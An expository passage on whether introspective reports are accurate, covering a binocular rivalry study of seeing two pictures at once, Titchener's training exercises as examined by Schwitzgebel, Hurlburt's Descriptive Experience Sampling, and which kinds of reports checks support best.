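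If "both" were only a stage in switching from one picture to the other, it should have been brief. It lasted 12.3 seconds on average, compared with 9.4 for the landscape and 8.7 for the face, although the differences weren't statistically significant. It should also have come mostly between a face and a landscape, rather than between two faces or two landscapes. It did so 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%, but the figure fell to 47%, indistinguishable from chance, when the researchers left out reports that lasted less than a fifth of a second. The longer reports of seeing both therefore don't seem to describe a mere transition. The durations are weaker evidence than the order of the reports, because the researchers had asked participants to divide their time evenly among the three ways of seeing.

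The brain evidence comes from 13 of the participants, because the other four had spent too little time in at least one of the three states. An area of the brain that responds strongly to places was more active when people reported a landscape than when they reported a face, which suggests that they were reporting these two states accurately. When people reported both, the area was less active than when they reported only a landscape, but its activity didn't clearly differ from when they reported only a face. People who saw only the face but pressed both keys might have produced the same result. Two areas that respond to faces didn't help settle this, because their activity didn't clearly differ between reports of a face and reports of a landscape.

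Filevich and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have been switching very rapidly between the two pictures, although they insisted that "simultaneous" was a better description. The study also had no comparison group of people who see the pictures only in alternation. It therefore gives modest support to the reports of seeing both pictures at once. It also suggests that when ordinary people's reports conflict with what experts assume about experience, the experts may be wrong.

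### Training the observer

Early experimental psychologists thought introspection needed as much practice as any other scientific skill. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first psychology laboratory, is said to have rejected data from anyone who had made fewer than 10,000 introspective observations in a laboratory. His student Titchener wrote a training manual of about 1,600 pages. He thought untrained people were no more neutral than trained ones, because everyone has preconceptions about the mind.

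Schwitzgebel (2004), in *Introspective Training Apprehensively Defended*, examines three of the manual's exercises. The most successful teaches students to hear combination tones, which are extra notes that people can hear when two others sound together. Most scientists think they arise in the ear. The easiest to hear has a frequency equal to the difference between the other two. Titchener's students began with notes of 1,584 and 1,980 hertz, which produce

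1,980 − 1,584 = 396 hertz,

a note two octaves below the lower of the two. They then moved on to fainter examples. Since theory predicts the pitch, a teacher could check a student's claim by playing several ordinary notes and asking which was closest to the one she heard.

Schwitzgebel doubts that listening for these tones is introspection, because it feels just like listening for a faint sound in the room. But he thinks the training helps people to introspect, since it gives them a way to pick out and name part of a complicated experience. He also asks whether a tone that a student learns to hear was always part of her experience or became part of it through practice. If a student still can't hear the tone, her teacher can't tell whether it is missing from her experience or she has overlooked it.

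The second exercise has no such check. Students sat in the dark for five minutes, stared at a bright window for twenty seconds, then closed their eyes and described the afterimages. Titchener claimed that beginners' reports were chaotic but that practised observers agreed on the main sequence of colours, which was blue, green, yellow, red, blue and green. But in 1913, after months of practice, Homuth reported mainly blue alternating with reddish or pinkish violet. In the 1920s, Berry found no consistent order, though a 1937 study found one fairly similar to Titchener's. Different lighting might explain some of the disagreement. Titchener also had students repeat the exercise until their reports were similar every time, so they may have learned to give consistent reports rather than accurate ones.

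Schwitzgebel suggests a better test, in which researchers would train people who don't know what sequence to expect and see whether their reports converge. If the reports converged, that would be good evidence that training had made them more accurate.

The third exercise asks students to look for faint illusions in simple figures such as a cross. Titchener claimed that the upper half of the vertical line looks longer than the lower half, but Schwitzgebel wasn't sure it looked longer to him. Researchers can ask people to adjust the lines until they look equal, but Gardner and Long found that the size of the error depended a lot on whether people adjusted the vertical or the horizontal line. Someone might therefore make consistent errors in the adjustment task without experiencing any illusion when just looking at the figure.

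Schwitzgebel thinks introspection is probably a skill that people can improve, and that researchers should try training again, but he also thinks training can teach people to find what their teacher expects. The early laboratories give reason for concern, since a historian cited by Velmans counted fewer than 12,000 distinct sensations catalogued in Oswald Külpe's laboratory and more than 44,000 in Titchener's. Velmans thinks the counts differed mainly because the laboratories trained people to attend to and describe their experience in different ways.

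### Catching experience at random moments

Hurlburt's method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, is meant to make introspection easier by asking people only about brief moments. Participants go about their day wearing an earpiece that beeps at unpredictable times. At each beep, they make notes on what they were experiencing just before it. Later an interviewer helps them describe those moments more clearly, and participants get better at this over several rounds.

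Each part of the method addresses a known source of error. People have little time to forget, and because the beeps are random, they can't pick moments that fit their theories about themselves. They describe one moment at a time and don't have to say what their experience is usually like or what caused it. These precautions are sensible, especially since many of Schwitzgebel's hardest questions ask people to generalise. But the interviews carry a risk. Dennett warns that a researcher and a participant can unintentionally lead each other into shared beliefs that disappear under proper testing.

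Hurlburt's approach has also led to a new account of the old dispute about whether people can have thoughts without images. According to Kane and colleagues, Monson and Hurlburt went back to the original studies and found that people in both camps' laboratories had described such thoughts, but that researchers who didn't believe in them had explained the descriptions away. If so, the dispute was mainly between theorists, and it is weaker evidence against introspection than psychologists have often supposed. But Hurlburt isn't a neutral judge, since his own participants regularly report thoughts of this kind.

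### Whether these methods raise accuracy

Limited evidence suggests that practice improves introspective reports. Students of combination tones learn to identify notes they used to miss, and their teachers can confirm the pitch. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* recommends intensive training with feedback for people who rate how clearly they see something. This can teach them to use each grade of a scale consistently, but trainers can't directly correct them about whether an experience was a glimpse or nearly clear, because trainers don't have access to it.

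Researchers can't check most of what Hurlburt's participants report, so they don't know how much his method improves accuracy. The best evidence comes indirectly from studies of mind-wandering, which also ask people about the moment just past. Other evidence supports the answers people give in those studies. But few of the studies include any practice, so they are better evidence for asking promptly than for Hurlburt's interviews and repeated training.

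### Which reports have the best support

The checks work best for simple comparisons between things a person is perceiving now, such as which of two lines looks longer or which patch looks brighter. People can look again and match one thing to another, and in some cases bodily measures change along with their reports. These are mostly reports about experiences of things in front of the person, as Bayne would expect. Reports that one's mind has just wandered also have good support, because they predict errors and bodily changes that people don't know about. Reports of synaesthetic colours have some support, because the colours affect what people can do.

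Reports that an experience was absent are harder to check because good performance on another task doesn't settle whether the person experienced anything, as in the dispute about blindsight.

The checks give least support to reports about the general nature of experience, such as whether joy always feels the same or whether thought has a phenomenal character of its own. Researchers have nothing to match such an experience with, and they don't know what else should differ depending on whether the report is true. Two philosophers who disagree about what thinking is like could match the same colours, solve the same problems equally fast and, as far as anyone knows, have similar brain activity.
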